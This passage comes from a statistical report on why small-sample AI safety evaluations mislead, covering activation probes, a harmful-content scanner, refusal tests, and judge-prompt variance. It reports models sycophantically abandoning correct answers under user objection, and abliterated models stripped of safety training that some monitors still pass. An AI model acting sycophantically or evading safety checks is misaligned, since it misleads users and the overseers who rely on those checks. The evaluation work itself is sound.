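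A researcher who decides after seeing the results whether a high score means safe or unsafe also doubles the number of chances, which raises the average best of 30 from 0.77 to about 0.81. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, tested a recent detector that rates a response as safe if its embedding (a list of numbers representing its text) is close to the average embedding of known safe responses. On one dataset, the detector's AUROC was between 0.36 and 0.41, depending on the encoder that produced the embeddings, so reversing the score would have given about 0.6. Kadadekar advises against reversing it because the right direction differed between datasets and the choice would depend on the test labels.

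Choosing a threshold on the same prompts used to measure accuracy also inflates that accuracy. With ten prompts of each kind and the best threshold for them, a useless score is right 62% of the time on average, instead of 50%.

Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, measured these effects by training classifiers on random numbers, where the true accuracy is 50%. In one common procedure, the analyst chooses features and settings using all the data, then runs K-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into K parts and tests a classifier on each part after fitting it on the others. This procedure gave accuracies far above 50% in small samples, and some of the bias remained with 1,000 cases. Choosing features on all the data added considerably more bias than choosing settings that way. Picking the best layer is a choice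 of features, so it is probably the more harmful kind of choice.

Vabalas and colleagues also collected 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people. Larger studies reported lower accuracy, with a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and the logarithm of the sample size. Faulty validation would produce this pattern, but so would journals publishing small studies only when the accuracy is high, and the survey can't separate the two. Either way, a high accuracy from a small study is probably inflated.

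### Holding the predictor fixed or refitting it

The simplest bootstrap fits the predictor once, then resamples the test prompts and recomputes the AUROC without refitting. The resulting interval measures how much this predictor's AUROC would change with other test prompts, but it doesn't include the variation from fitting the predictor on other prompts.

Kadadekar divides responses into training, validation and test sets, keeping all responses to one prompt together and removing exact duplicates. The study fits a direction on the training set, then resamples whole test prompts 500 times to get confidence intervals. For one encoder, on one set of paired responses, the difference between the average safe and unsafe embeddings had an AUROC of 0.67, with an interval of 0.66 to 0.68. Kadadekar describes the intervals as conditional on the fitted direction, so they leave out the variation that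 would come from refitting it on different training data. With 16,352 training responses, refitting would probably change the direction little, but with 16 pairs it could change it a lot.

A bootstrap interval that keeps the predictor fixed is right for someone who plans to use that exact probe, provided that the test prompts were not used to fit or choose it. An interval for a claim about a method, such as "probes on middle layers detect harmful requests", must also include the variation from refitting the probe. If the bootstrap resamples the same prompts that were used to fit or choose the probe, the interval supports neither kind of claim. For example, a probe that has memorised random labels for 40 prompts has an AUROC of 1 in every resample, so its interval runs from 1 to 1.

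A refitting bootstrap repeats every fitting and selection step on each resample, including the choice of layer, direction and threshold. The analyst still has to choose which prompts to score each new predictor on. Scoring it on the resample used to fit it overstates its accuracy, just as scoring the original predictor on its own fitting prompts does.

### Harrell's and Efron's corrections

Statisticians call the gap between a predictor's accuracy on the data used to fit it and its accuracy on new data "optimism". Frank Harrell's method estimates this gap as follows.

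1. Fit the predictor on all the prompts and record its apparent AUROC, *θ*(app).
2. Draw a resample and repeat every fitting and selection step on it.
3. Compute the new predictor's AUROC on the resample, *θ*(boot), and on the original prompts, *θ*(orig).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, and average *θ*(boot) − *θ*(orig) to estimate the optimism.
5. Subtract the optimism from *θ*(app).

Step 3 tests the refitted predictor mostly on prompts used to fit it, because a resample contains about 63% of the original prompts. Iba and colleagues note that this overlap can make the corrected figure too high.

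Efron's .632 method scores each refitted predictor only on the prompts that its resample left out. The average of these scores, *θ*(out), is a little pessimistic because each predictor learned from fewer distinct prompts. The method therefore mixes it with the apparent value:

*θ*(.632) = 0.368 × *θ*(app) + 0.632 × *θ*(out).

A predictor that has memorised its prompts still gets credit for *θ*(app), so Efron and Robert Tibshirani adjusted the weights for the amount of overfitting. For an AUROC, the .632+ estimate is

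*θ*(.632+) = (1 − *w*) × *θ*(app) + *w* × *θ*(out), where *w* = 0.632 / (1 − 0.368*R*)

and *R* = (*θ*(app) − *θ*(out)) / (*θ*(app) − 0.5). *R* is 0 without overfitting and 1 when the predictor does no better than chance on the prompts left out.

The table applies the formulas to two hypothetical probes. One is useless; it has thousands of dimensions and memorises any labels. The other is partly overfitted and has an AUROC of 0.95 on the prompts it was fitted to. Versions of it refitted on bootstrap resamples have an average AUROC of 0.98 on their own resamples, 0.88 on the original prompts and 0.70 on the prompts left out of their resamples.

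| | Useless probe | Partly overfitted probe |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent AUROC | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Harrell | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| .632 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| .632+ | 0.50 | 0.75 |

Harrell's method gives the useless probe an AUROC of 0.93 because the refitted probe scores the prompts it was refitted on almost perfectly and gives the others scores near the middle. It therefore orders a pair at random only when neither prompt was used in the refit, which happens for about 14% of pairs. A high-dimensional probe corrected with this method could have a high AUROC even if it has no predictive ability.

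Medical prediction models are rarely built under such extreme conditions. Iba and colleagues used data on 2,188 heart-attack patients to predict death within 30 days. A logistic regression with 8 predictors had an apparent AUROC of 0.819 and one with 17 had 0.832, but all three corrections lowered both to about 0.81, so the extra predictors had mainly fitted noise. In their simulations, the three methods performed well with roughly ten or more events per predictor. In smaller samples all three were biased, and .632+ had the smallest bias except with penalised regression, where its total error was sometimes larger than the others'. Safety researchers often use penalised probes on very small samples, so none of these corrections can replace testing on new prompts.

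Duplicates within a resample can also leak between fitting and testing. Suppose the analyst draws 40 prompts with replacement and then chooses a layer by five-fold cross-validation inside the resample. About 55% of the held-out prompts would have an exact copy among the prompts used for fitting. A flexible probe could memorise those copies and appear accurate, so the analyst would favour the layers where it memorises best. Putting all copies of a prompt in the same fold prevents this. Reworded versions of one request, which are common in AdvBench and other safety lists, can cause the same problem even without a bootstrap, and should also be kept in one fold.

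### Nested cross-validation and untouched prompts

Nested cross-validation keeps selection separate from testing by running one cross-validation inside another. With five outer folds, the analyst sets aside a fifth of the prompts and runs the whole procedure on the rest, including an inner cross-validation that chooses the layer and penalty. The analyst then tests the resulting probe on the prompts set aside, and repeats the process for the other four folds. In simulations by Vabalas and colleagues, this method gave about 50% accuracy on random data at every sample size, as did a simple split into training and test data.

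Each outer fold may select a different layer, so the final figure measures the procedure rather than one particular probe. If the five folds choose layers that are far apart, the preference for any one layer is probably due to chance in the sample.

How the analyst combines the folds affects the AUROC estimate. *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets* (Smith, Seaman and colleagues, 2014) compared methods on medical screening data. Sample splitting, leave-one-out cross-validation and a single round of ordinary cross-validation gave biased or less precise results. Repeated cross-validation, bootstrapping and leave-pair-out cross-validation did better. Leave-pair-out cross-validation removes one positive and one negative case at a time and checks whether the refitted model orders them correctly.

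An extreme example shows how leave-one-out cross-validation can go wrong. Suppose there are ten harmful and ten safe responses, and a model ignores the prompt and predicts the share of harmful responses in its training data. That share is 9 out of 19 when a harmful response is left out and 10 out of 19 when a safe one is. Every harmful response therefore gets a lower score than every safe one, and the AUROC is 0 instead of the 0.5 expected from chance.

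The cleanest test uses enough prompts that nobody looked at while building the predictor, and uses them only once. At an AUROC of 0.8, 20 positive and 20 negative test prompts give a confidence interval of about 0.65 to 0.95, while 100 of each give 0.74 to 0.86. A study with only 40 prompts can't set aside 200, so researchers accept the wide interval, use nested cross-validation or write more prompts, as some later did for published findings. Even unseen prompts don't help if the harmful ones share superficial wording, because a probe can learn the wording instead of harmfulness.

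### A scanner built on sixteen pairs

Messenger's scanner uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts: harmful content, resistance to injected instructions and the ability to refuse. In one harmful-content pair, the first prompt asks how to build an explosive device at home and the second how to build a birdhouse. The scanner records the activation at the last word of each prompt, subtracts the average for the harmless prompts from the average for the harmful ones, and measures the distance between the two classes along the resulting direction in standard deviations. It repeats this for layers between 40% and 80% of the model's depth and keeps the layer with the largest separation. A separation above 3.5 is a pass, 2.0 to 3.5 a warning and below 2.0 critical. The concept with the lowest separation determines the overall result.

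The same 32 prompts thus determine the direction, the layer and the separation. The σ in Google's "4–8σ" is the distance between two groups relative to the spread of individual prompts, not a measure of statistical confidence, which also depends on the number of prompts. If the activations follow bell curves, a separation of 3.5 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99, so models that pass look almost perfect on their 32 prompts.

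Messenger tested 14 models and calculated each interval from 1,000 resamples of the 16 pairs. The table shows eight of the models for the harmful-content concept. Compliance is the share of harmful requests the model went along with, out of 20 from a public benchmark. The published shares are consistent with counting partial compliance as half.

| Model | Separation | 95% interval | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
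| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 8.37 | 3.64–7.95 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 5.67 | 4.03–10.30 | 0.57 |
| DarkIdol (uncensored Llama 3.1 8B) | 5.45 | 2.36–6.08 | 0.97 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 4.66 | 2.91–7.21 | 0.05 |
| Gemma 2 9B, abliterated | 4.54 | 2.53–6.61 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 1.39 | 0.95–2.74 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.69 | 0.76–2.70 | 0.75 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 0.48 | 0.52–1.63 | 0.88 |

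Across all 14 models and three concepts, the median interval is 3.36 units wide, almost as large as the pass mark of 3.5, and 26 of the 42 intervals include the pass mark. Most of this width comes from having so few pairs. Even for a direction chosen in advance, the usual formula for a standardised difference gives an interval about 2.7 units wide at a separation of 4.7. Narrowing that interval to one unit would take about 115 pairs.

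### Do the estimates run high?

The estimate for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, 8.37, lies above its own interval of 3.64 to 7.95. Messenger takes this as a sign that single-run estimates are too high, because the method picks the direction that best separates these particular pairs, and recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead. Choosing and scoring a direction on the same pairs does inflate the separation, but the intervals are poor evidence of this. The two Llama base models, which have had no safety training, have estimates below their intervals. In nine of the other 12 models, the harmful-content estimate lies in the lower half of its interval. Skewed intervals may account for some of these cases, but a general upward bias should have pushed most estimates toward the upper ends of their intervals.

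The scanner's code seems to recompute each direction on the resampled pairs, which probably explains both kinds of mismatch. If it had kept the directions fixed, the resampled values for the Llama 3.2 3B base model would have scattered around 0.48, and the interval could not have started at 0.52. When the classes barely differ, the recomputed direction fits the extra randomness in each resample, which raises the measured separation. When the separation is large, duplicates can lower it. A prompt drawn three times shifts the direction towards itself and then stands out from the rest of its class, which widens the spread and shrinks the ratio.

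A bootstrap treats the original sample as if it were the population. Taken at face value, resampled values below 8.37 would therefore mean that the method underestimates the separation, the opposite of Messenger's reading. For both base models, the lower end of the interval is above the estimate, so it isn't a cautious summary for every model. To measure the inflation, an evaluator would have to choose the direction and layer on some pairs and calculate the separation on others. Messenger mentions cross-validated selection of the direction as a future improvement, but kept the existing method so that results stay comparable with the original tool.

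### The pass mark and the link to behaviour

Messenger set the scanner's pass mark using the same models it was then reported to classify. *AMS*, the scanner's page on the Python software catalogue PyPI, explains that a mark of 3.5 passes every instruction-tuned model and gives a warning for an abliterated one, which scored 3.3. Messenger later tested the thresholds by leave-one-out cross-validation, each time recalculating them from 13 models and classifying the fourteenth. This classified 10 of the 14 models correctly (71%, with a Wilson interval of about 45% to 88%). Passing every model would have been correct for seven. The recalculated pass mark ranged from 2.97 to 4.55, depending on which model was left out.

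Messenger argues that the four errors have explanations and aren't noise. Two concern labels. Mistral 7B Instruct, for example, is labeled safety-trained but complied with 95% of the harmful requests. The other two are unsafe models that passed, DarkIdol and the abliterated Gemma. A separate check, which compares a model's direction with that of a trusted original, caught Gemma but not DarkIdol. The explanations are plausible, but Messenger found them by examining the same 14 models, so they need testing on others.

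The choice of models also affects the result. Both base models among the 14 are Llama models, and both score below 0.7, which supports the view that safety training creates the separation. But an appendix lists the Gemma 2 9B base model at 5.29, above its safety-trained version at 4.66, and the base model passes on all three concepts. One counterexample doesn't prove that the scanner fails on other model families, but we can't use a 14-model test that excludes it to estimate how often a model without safety training would pass.

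The paper's main evidence that separation predicts behaviour is a correlation of −0.546 with compliance across the 14 models (*p* = 0.043). An approximate 95% interval for it is −0.83 to −0.02, which allows anything from a strong relationship to almost none. The rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the models, is −0.42 and not significant (*p* = 0.13). Messenger also tried the lowest separation of the three concepts as the predictor, and neither correlation was significant, so only one of the four tests reached the usual threshold.

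That test also depends heavily on the estimate for Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, which lies outside its own interval. Leaving that model out changes the correlation to −0.47 and raises the *p*-value to about 0.10. Five of the 14 models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, so the sample doesn't contain 14 independent cases, and each compliance rate rests on only 20 prompts. Messenger accepts that the sample is too small, advises against using single estimates as a deployment gate, and suggests testing at least 30 models. If the correlation stayed at −0.546 with 30 independent models, its interval would be about −0.76 to −0.23.

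## What happened to small-sample safety findings when more prompts were tested?

An effect measured on ten prompts may shrink or vanish on fifty. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, document a safety example from a study of models that train on their own answers. (They are a different team from the one behind the housing-scam scenarios.)

### A ten-point fall in refusals

The team trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on its own solutions to mathematics problems for three rounds and saved a copy, or checkpoint, after each round. One version used a method called STaR, which trains only on solutions that reach the correct answer. Another trained on solutions whose answers matched the majority of the model's eight attempts. Earlier studies had reported that such training can weaken a model's refusals, so the team also gave the checkpoints a short refusal test.

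With ten prompts, the STaR model's refusal rate fell by 10 points across the checkpoints, in line with the earlier reports. But the rate fluctuated between checkpoints, and a 10-point drop on ten prompts is equivalent to one prompt going from always refused to never refused.

The team then tested 50 prompts from nine categories, including fraud, violence and self-harm, and sampled four responses to each prompt at every checkpoint. A response counted as a refusal if a refusal phrase appeared in its first 400 characters. The team ran this test three times on the same stored checkpoints, so the runs differ only because of randomness in the responses. The table gives the change in refusal rate in percentage points, with 95% intervals for all but the first run, for which the team kept only totals.

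| Training method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | −5.0 | −1.0 (−8.5 to 6.5) | −0.5 (−6.8 to 5.8) |
| Majority vote | −1.5 | −11.5 (−19.6 to −3.4) | −0.5 (−8.0 to 7.0) |

The majority-vote model's second run showed a statistically significant 11.5-point drop in refusals, while the other two runs gave 1.5 and 0.5 points. A team that ran the test only once could have happened to get the second result and reported it.

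The four responses to each prompt tend to agree, so the 200 responses at each checkpoint carried about as much information as 70 to 110 independent ones (a design effect of 1.8 to 2.8). Ignoring this would have given a standard error of 3.2 to 3.5 points instead of 4.4 to 5.7. The published intervals are somewhat narrower than the larger standard errors imply, presumably because they are based on each prompt's change from before to after training.

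With 50 prompts, the smallest change the test would detect with 80% power is about 11 points, and the suspected fall was about 10. Xu and colleagues therefore conclude only that any change in refusals from self-training is smaller than about 11 points, which could mean no change or one large enough to matter.

Their caution is justified, but the 11-point limit is less well supported. A study misses a true effect the size of its minimum detectable effect one time in five, so that figure isn't an upper limit, and one of the intervals extends to a fall of almost 20 points. All six changes in the table are negative, averaging −2.2 points for STaR and −4.5 for majority vote. They come from the same 50 prompts, so they aren't six independent signs of a decline, but a real loss of a few points could produce the same pattern. The keyword rule adds some doubt because it would count a vague deflection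 without a refusal phrase as compliance.

The smallest detectable change is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts. Detecting a 5-point fall would take about 240 prompts of this kind, and a 3-point fall about 670.

### What an unchanged model scores

Most of *Phantom Gains* is about mathematics. In that part, the team measured the null of each statistic, its value when nothing has changed, by running a frozen copy of the model through the same evaluation as the trained versions. Because the frozen copy received no training, any gain or loss it shows is measurement error.

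One common method records a single answer to each problem at temperature 0 and counts the problems that a model gains or loses. On 200 problems, the frozen model appeared to lose nine and gain six between two evaluations. If the model had been trained between them, this would have looked like evidence that training destroys more ability than it adds. The way the server groups requests caused part of the difference. In a separate test, 16 of 200 verdicts changed when the team sent 64 requests at a time, and 4 changed when it sent them one by one.

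Another statistic counts "expanded" problems, which the original model failed in all 128 attempts and the trained model solved at least once. The frozen model expanded 7 of the 25 problems that the original model had always failed, or 28%. Chance could easily produce this result. A problem with a 0.5% chance of success per attempt has a 53% chance of going unsolved in 128 attempts and a 47% chance of being solved at least once in the next 128.

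The apparent fix of requiring two successes was also a small-sample finding. All seven problems had exactly one success, so the frozen model's rate fell to 0 out of 25 under this rule. The study's 11 separate evaluations of the untrained model give 110 ordered before-and-after pairs, and across these the rate under the same rule was 5.8%, with an interval of 3.8% to 7.8%. Majority-vote training had expanded 1 of 21 problems, or 4.8%, which is no more than an untrained model would produce. Estimates from only four of the 11 evaluations ranged from 2.2% to 9.8%, depending on which four the team used.

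The team's replacement test pools all 11 evaluations, giving 1,408 attempts per problem, and tests each problem separately with a correction for multiple tests. It detected no improvements when the team held out each untrained evaluation in turn and treated it as a trained model. It did detect improvements after distillation, which here means training on a stronger model's solutions. Of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, distillation improved 8 to 11, depending on the training seed, while self-training improved 0 to 2. Among the ten it never solved, distillation improved 5 and self-training 2. That difference was not significant, so the team limits its claim to all 22 problems as a group.

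The frozen control did not cover the refusal test, but the three reruns similarly show how much the measured change varies when the models stay the same. A safety team can make the same check by testing an unchanged model twice and reporting the difference. If a study trains several versions of one model, evaluating each version before training already provides the data.

### A probe that faded with more data

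Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, studied sycophancy, the tendency of models to defer to users at the expense of accuracy. Each model answered a trivia question, received one of four scripted objections, such as "Are you sure?", and answered again. When the first answer was correct, Qwen2.5-1.5B switched to a wrong one 42% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B 43% of the time.

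They then looked for a direction in the activations, just before the second answer, that separated the cases where the model gave in from those where it held firm. In a pilot with 52 cases from 13 questions, the direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the cases used to fit it, and the AUROC was between 0.7 and 0.8 at every layer. As the data grew to 355 cases from 90 questions, the AUROC at the chosen layer fell from 0.79 to 0.62. They could have seen the problem in the pilot, where the AUROC was 0.53, close to guessing, when they scored each question with a direction fitted only on the other questions.

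With all the data, the best cross-validated AUROC was 0.58 for Qwen and 0.55 for Llama, well below the 0.70 required in advance. Qwen's result was just above the 0.574 threshold derived from randomly shuffled labels, but this is weak evidence of a signal because it is the best of 28 layers. With shuffled labels, the AUROC averaged 0.504 with a standard deviation of 0.035, so the best of 28 independent layers with no signal would average about 0.57.

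The same procedure had an AUROC of 1.000 at telling prompts with an objection from prompts without one. This control rules out a broken procedure, but it was an easy test. The signal appeared in the first few layers, and the researchers note that prompt length and format probably account for much of it. The control therefore doesn't show that the procedure could find a subtle signal.

A behavioural result from the same study held up better. Qwen gave in more often to "Are you sure?" than to an emotional appeal, and Llama did the opposite. The gaps, 12 points for Qwen and 15 for Llama, were significant after a Bonferroni correction. The researchers split each model's questions into two halves of 69 to 90, and each gap had the same direction in both halves. Its size was less stable, at 6 points in one half and 17 in the other for Qwen, and 10 and 19 for Llama. The study tested only one small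 model from each family, so the result may not extend to other Qwen or Llama models.

Statistical significance doesn't guarantee that a finding will hold up with more data. In a pilot of 50 questions, Aamir and Bin Adil saw another pattern in 5 of 24 cases in one group and none of 72 in the other. An exact test would give *p* = 0.0007 if the cases were independent, but the pattern disappeared when they collected four times as much data.

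### A stable score that measured something else

The label-free scoring study by Gautam and colleagues shows a different kind of failure. Two of its scores come from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that rates conversations on 38 scales. The score for unprompted bizarre behaviour separated safe from abliterated models only at the smallest size, with an AUROC of 0.83. The score for generally concerning behaviour separated them almost perfectly at every size and with all four combinations of judge and auditor, the model that questions the one under test.

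This comparison is across model sizes, with the same number of scenarios for each. Each size has only one pair of models, so the 0.83 may describe a real difference between those two models that doesn't extend to other pairs. More reruns would measure that difference more precisely but wouldn't show whether other pairs differ in the same way.

Average ratings explain the difference between the scores. The bizarre-behaviour score was higher for the smallest safe model than for the largest, but it hardly differed between the safe and abliterated versions of the middle-sized model. It mainly tracked capability rather than safety, even though it was reliable by the usual checks. The identity of the tested model explained about half of the score's variance, and the judge and auditor explained almost none.

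The safe and abliterated versions differed by more than 3.5 points on the 10-point concerning-behaviour score. Ten reruns reduced the remaining random variation to below 0.1 points, so the versions were easy to separate. The score's 12 near-perfect results are limited evidence, because all three model pairs belong to the Qwen3.5 family and the abliterated versions come from one publisher.

### A reversal and a stable result outside safety

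A comparison in the mathematics part of *Phantom Gains* also changed direction when more problems were tested. In a pilot with 112 problems, 54% of the problems whose status changed under majority-vote training changed for the worse, compared with 42% for STaR. With 1,163 problems, the figures were 38% and 42%, and the difference was not significant (*p* = 0.41). The pilot had only 24 changed problems, too few to rank the two methods.

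By contrast, the result in Murin's (2026) *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction* changed little as the sample grew. Murin gave a language model three differently worded prompts for extracting the same information from hospital discharge notes and measured agreement between the outputs with Cohen's kappa. The median kappa was 0.70 on 150 notes, 0.66 on 1,000 and 0.65 on 5,000. The slight fall may come partly from a rule that excluded fields with fewer than ten positive findings, because more fields with rare findings reach that minimum in larger samples.

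Murin had used the first 150 notes to revise one of the prompts, reducing the targeted disagreements from 547 to 75. This could have inflated the agreement measured on those notes. To check, Murin froze the prompts and tested them once on 150 other notes, where kappa was again 0.70.

These cases can't show how often small-sample findings fail. *Phantom Gains*, for instance, set out to collect measurement failures, so it was likely to contain them.

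### The same problem in brain imaging

Brain-imaging researchers have studied the problem for longer and with far more data. In 2018 Gaël Varoquaux showed in *Cross-validation failure* that the accuracy of a predictor cross-validated on 100 samples has an error of about ±10 percentage points. The binomial formula gives nearly the same figure for 100 independent cases at 50% accuracy. He also showed that the standard error researchers usually compute across the folds greatly understates this error.

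Cross-validation removes the advantage of testing on the fitting data, but it doesn't make a small test precise. In the pilot by Aamir and Bin Adil, the near-chance cross-validated AUROC of 0.53 was a reason to doubt the direction, but 13 questions were too few to rule out that it was moderately useful.

In 2022, Scott Marek, Brenden Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*. They looked for links between brain features and traits such as cognitive ability in three datasets with about 50,000 people in total. The median correlation was 0.01, and the largest that replicated was 0.16. A typical study in the field had about 25 participants. When the true correlation is zero, 95% of samples that size show a correlation between about −0.40 and 0.40, so a small study could find a significant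 link only by greatly overestimating it. By the standard formula, detecting a correlation of 0.16 with 80% power takes about 300 people, and detecting one of 0.06 takes about 2,200.

In 2023, Tamas Spisak, Ulrike Bingel and Tor Wager disputed the general conclusion that such studies need thousands of people. They argued that predictors combining many brain features can replicate with a few hundred participants for some traits, if researchers use cross-validation to avoid inflated estimates. The original team maintained that most associations would still need much larger samples. Much of the disagreement is about which effects are large enough to study with a moderate sample, which varies by trait and method.

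Safety researchers could copy one part of Marek's method without collecting new data. They could repeatedly draw 10, 50 or 100 prompts from a benchmark with many hundreds and count how often a difference found in the full set fails to appear in the smaller samples. This would give a failure rate for each sample size, which individual cases can't provide.

### Effect size, choices and the unit of replication

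The effects that survived were large compared with the measurement noise. Extrapolating from the published intervals for 50 prompts suggests a standard error of 7 to 9 points for ten prompts, so the original 10-point fall in refusals was little more than one standard error. The gaps in how Qwen and Llama responded to objections were about three and four standard errors. Distillation raised accuracy by 13 to 16 points under all three training seeds, while the changes under majority-vote training ranged from −1.5 to 3.3 points. There was little or no effect for the fading probe to find.

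Some of the findings failed because choices were made on the same data used to test them. The probe fitted a direction with 1,536 numbers to 52 cases and could pick any of 28 layers. Murin also tuned a prompt on a small sample, but tested it on notes that had not been used for tuning. The refusal test involved no fitting, so its failure came from a noisy measurement. Selective reporting would have had a similar effect. A team that published only the most striking of the six changes in the refusal table would have shown an 11.5-point loss.

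The number of separate questions, prompts or models behind a result often matters more than the reported number of observations. The 52 cases in the probe's pilot came from 13 questions, the 200 responses in each refusal test came from 50 prompts, and the 20 runs behind each AUROC in the label-free study came from two models. Collecting more cases, responses or runs of the same kind would not add questions, prompts or models. Murin's 5,000 notes came from 5,000 different hospital admissions, so the effective sample size was much closer to 5,000.

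A report should therefore count both prompts and responses. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* examines the safety card mentioned earlier, Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which counts only prompts. Four of its 328 prompts drew a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. If the prompts are independent, the exact 95% interval for the share of such prompts is about 0.3% to 3.1%. In one of the four cases, about half of the sampled responses were affected, but the card doesn't count harmful responses, so readers can't check how strongly the responses to a prompt agree.

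## What does a correct interval over prompts still leave out?

An interval from resampling prompts estimates how much a score would change with other prompts of the same kind, using the same model and grading method. An error that affects every prompt alike is present in every resample, so it doesn't widen the interval. Adding prompts narrows the interval around the wrong value.

Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured a large error of this kind on a multiple-choice science test. They asked five small models 500 questions each, and one version of the instructions told the models to reason before answering. The scoring program read only the first character of each response, which was now often the start of a word such as "Let" and not an answer letter. Average accuracy fell from 80% to 14%, and the bootstrap interval for the fall excluded zero for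 every model. Another program, which searched the same responses for the stated answer, scored 76% of them as correct.

A simplified variance formula shows why more prompts don't help. Suppose an evaluator averages the verdicts of *J* judges on *n* prompts. Then

Var(score) = *σ*²(prompts) / *n* + *σ*²(judges) / *J*,

where *σ*²(prompts) is the variance between prompts and *σ*²(judges) is the variance between the scores that different judges would give on an unlimited number of prompts. Most benchmarks have a single judge, so their data can't reveal the size of the second term.

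### The wording of the judge's instructions

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of HarmBench's 400 requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled each response under all 12 versions of its judging instructions. All 12 defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful behaviour. Half told the judge to check the response claim by claim, and half asked for one overall verdict. Within each half, three versions gave the judge an expert persona and three described the task neutrally. The three versions in each of these four groups differed only in wording.

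DeepSeek V3 had a harmful-response rate of 13.3% under one version of the judge prompt and 37.5% under another, a swing of 24.2 points (interval 20.4 to 28.7). Wording alone moved the rate by up to 20.1 points (16.4 to 24.0). In the group of prompts that combined the expert persona with claim-by-claim checking, one version described the judge as an "expert in AI safety assessment" and another as a "seasoned content safety specialist", and the rates were 13.3% and 33.3% respectively. Across the six models, the overall swing averaged 13.4 points and the largest swing within a group averaged 10.8 points.

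With 400 requests, the ordinary 95% interval around 13.3% would run from about 10% to 17%, and the interval around 37.5% from about 33% to 42%. Each would be correct for its version of the instructions. Zhang's interval for the swing comes from resampling the requests while the 12 versions, the judge and the responses stay fixed, so it doesn't show how far a thirteenth version might move the rate.

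The formula roughly estimates the total uncertainty. DeepSeek's 12 rates average 26%, with a standard deviation of 8.8 points. If an evaluator's instructions were picked at random from versions like these, the 95% intervals would be as follows.

| Design | Counting prompts only | Counting prompts and wording |
|---|---|---|
| 400 prompts, one version | ± 4.3 points | ± 18 points |
| 4,000 prompts, one version | ± 1.4 points | ± 17 points |
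| 400 prompts, average of 12 versions | ± 4.3 points | ± 6.6 points |

Copyright requests probably produced most of the change. Their rate moved by 39.6 points between wordings, while no other category's rate moved by more than 5.4. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they could account for about 10 points of the roughly 12-point change in the six models' average rate. Defining harm as actionable information doesn't make clear whether a paraphrased song lyric counts as harmful, so judges have to guess.

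Comparisons between models were more stable across versions than the rates themselves. A strict version raises both models' rates, so part of its effect cancels in the difference. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed places between at least two versions in 83.6% of Zhang's resamples, but in the published rates GLM-5 was less safe under nine versions, Sonnet was less safe under two, and they tied under one. The size of a gap is less stable than its direction. DeepSeek's harmful-response rate was 10 points higher than GPT-4.1's under one version and 32 points higher under another.

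Zhang had no human labels for the disputed responses, so the study can't show which version is closest to the truth.

### Several judges

To measure this variation, an evaluator has to score the same responses with several judges and several versions of their instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) does this for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the non-profit MLCommons, which funded the work. Messing used 141 responses from four leading models to 36 prompts. Differences between three judges contributed 43.8% of the variance of the overall score, and disagreement between judges about particular responses added 16.7%.

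Messing also showed that the usual interval gets less reliable as data accumulate. Three judges with five versions of their instructions rated 4,676 pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. Messing took the average over all the judges and versions as the true value. An interval from one judge and one version had reasonable coverage with 100 pairs, but only 78% with 2,000, because it had narrowed and missed the panel's average more often. The averaged design kept its coverage at 95% or more. These figures measure agreement with the panel, so a bias shared by all its members would go undetected.

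In Messing's analysis of AILuminate, the wording of the instructions contributed less than 0.5% of the variance, and wording effects that differed from judge to judge contributed another 12.4%. The first figure seems to contradict Zhang. One likely reason it is so small is that 94% of the AILuminate responses were safe, so few were open to dispute. Zhang's data have the same pattern, since GPT-4.1 never exceeded 5.2% and moved by only 2.1 points. The share due to wording therefore depends on how many borderline responses a model gives, and an evaluator can't carry it over from another benchmark.

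Messing projects that using three judges and three versions on all 141 responses would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Increasing to five versions and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and cut the standard error by only another 5%.

Some judge error does shrink with more prompts. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), which isn't about safety, finds that 44.7% of the variance in one set of judge scores was random variation between repeated calls about the same question. Zhang set the judge's temperature to 0, which hides such variation. If the errors on different prompts are independent, they average out, and the spread between prompts already includes them. More prompts don't remove the error of a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient.

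If a judge is equally strict with two models, its error cancels in the difference between their scores. Gautam and colleagues make this point about their comparison of safe and abliterated models. When they analysed only the safe versions, the judge and auditor explained more of the variance than before, but the identity of the tested model still explained the most.

### Human raters

Human raters also differ in strictness, and most rate many items. A strict rater who labels 350 conversations shifts 350 labels in the same direction. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied what happens when a bootstrap doesn't account for this. In DICES 350, one of their datasets, 123 raters each judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations.

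They compared two ways of resampling. The first redraws conversations and raters separately and keeps each drawn rater's labels on all the drawn conversations, similar to the grid of prompts and trained models described earlier. The second redraws the raters for every conversation, so a strict rater may be included for one conversation but not the next. Differences in strictness then average out across conversations, although in a real study the same people would rate them all.

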